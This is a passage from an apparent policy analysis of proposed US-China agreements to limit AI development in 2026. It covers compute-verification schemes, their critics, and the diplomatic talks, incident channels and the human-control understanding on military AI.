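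A more serious problem is that if the deal collapsed, the chips built in the meantime could make a new race much faster than the old one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares these extra chips to tinder. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster, the extra chips make little difference. But if the risk of disaster without a deal was 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have kept the race slow, a failed agreement could be much worse than no agreement.

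Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. In Forethought's example, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could stop the messages if it detected a breach. This arrangement would shorten the response time and leave the cheating country with fewer chips for a new race, but it would also make a false alarm extremely expensive.

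*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that an enemy has launched missiles, but a dangerous advance in AI might become apparent only when experts who often disagree all agreed that it had happened. A government might also use the switch for unrelated reasons, perhaps because its own economy depended less on AI chips. The critique's other main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In the scenario's example, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents settle the dispute through bargaining and threats.

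Until the parties agree on a rule, inspectors can establish which method a company used but can't call it a breach. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely organised deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure. He may be right, but a government would probably want to know the rules before deciding whether to make its data centres vulnerable to a rival.

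The Plan A team puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about their estimates. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The United States could then start without foreign inspectors. He believes Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so this approach might slow China too.

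### Two objections to any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that AI is a general capability, so states cannot count it and cap it like a weapon. The same model could write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins in a single day, and an inspector would see no change in the hardware. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

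Their example is a good reason to doubt agreements that limit how states use AI. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a limit on training runs, which applies whatever the model is for. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model weights and talent are not suited to inspections or ceilings. Yet they recommend strict export controls on chips, including chips already abroad, and on access through the cloud. To enforce these controls, a government would have to trace many of the same chips as treaty inspectors would, although it would not need to check every training run.

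Their political argument is harder to answer. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies do not obey it. They also point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did little about it. Better verification would not have helped there. Still, arms control has a more mixed record than they suggest. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, but no evidence has emerged that it kept far more long-range nuclear weapons than its treaties allowed.

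Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down, but Chinese officials say almost the opposite. After the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused their leaders of spreading "threat narratives", according to the Russian news outlet The Insider, which summarised a Washington Post report. The state newspaper Global Times said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China's minister of state security wrote that some countries use national security as a cover for denying others advanced technology.

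These statements serve Beijing's interests, but the suspicion has some basis. Four months before Amodei proposed his slowdown, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Washington also restricts the chips China can buy. From Beijing's point of view, a limit on training could make the American lead permanent.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman explains why critics in each country can believe that an agreement would favour the other country. A deal that attracted China would probably give it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would find hard to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Inspectors can check whether both sides are keeping the terms, but this doesn't resolve either objection.

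### The diplomacy of 2026

Proposals from American companies in 2026 went much further than anything the two governments agreed. On 12 September, Amodei asked the United States to seek international limits with Beijing, although he also described China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI. The Insider reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that weekend to work together to restrain the pace of development. Trump rejected the idea of slowing down the following Monday. Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside companies could produce some of the evidence needed to verify a slowdown, but a foreign government would have to trust those evaluators or send its own.

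Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

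*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of a dialogue on AI. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the statements are otherwise nearly identical. Both say that the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither requires a country to limit or declare anything, so the only thing to verify is whether the meetings take place.

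The incident channel ranks first because poor verification does the least harm there. It was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026) cites a Reuters report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency notification mechanism in September, but that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use their November talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. Shared tests could help later if an agreement limited capability, because both governments would at least know what they were measuring.

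Meanwhile, the United States was building an arrangement that excluded China. In November, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains that includes cooperation against theft and smuggling. The signatories include Japan and South Korea, so the arrangement could help track chips and equipment. An agreement on training would need similar records. But China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in the sector, and China would probably not accept chip records that only its rivals controlled.

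Trump and Xi reached a further understanding when they met in Shenzhen in November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so the public knows its terms mainly from Bessent's account.

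TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might meet the agreement's wording without having much control. Even if the rule were precise, an observer would need to know how a rival's armed forces make decisions, which is among the things they are least willing to reveal. The agreement therefore resembles the Oxford study's rules for weapons much more than its rules for data centres.

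An understanding between two governments to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a war may have some value even without verification. If a government fears that its own machines could start a war by mistake, it has a reason to keep people in charge whatever its rival does. But commanders would have a reason to break the understanding if they came to believe that faster automated decisions would win a war, and neither government has announced a way for the other to detect a violation.
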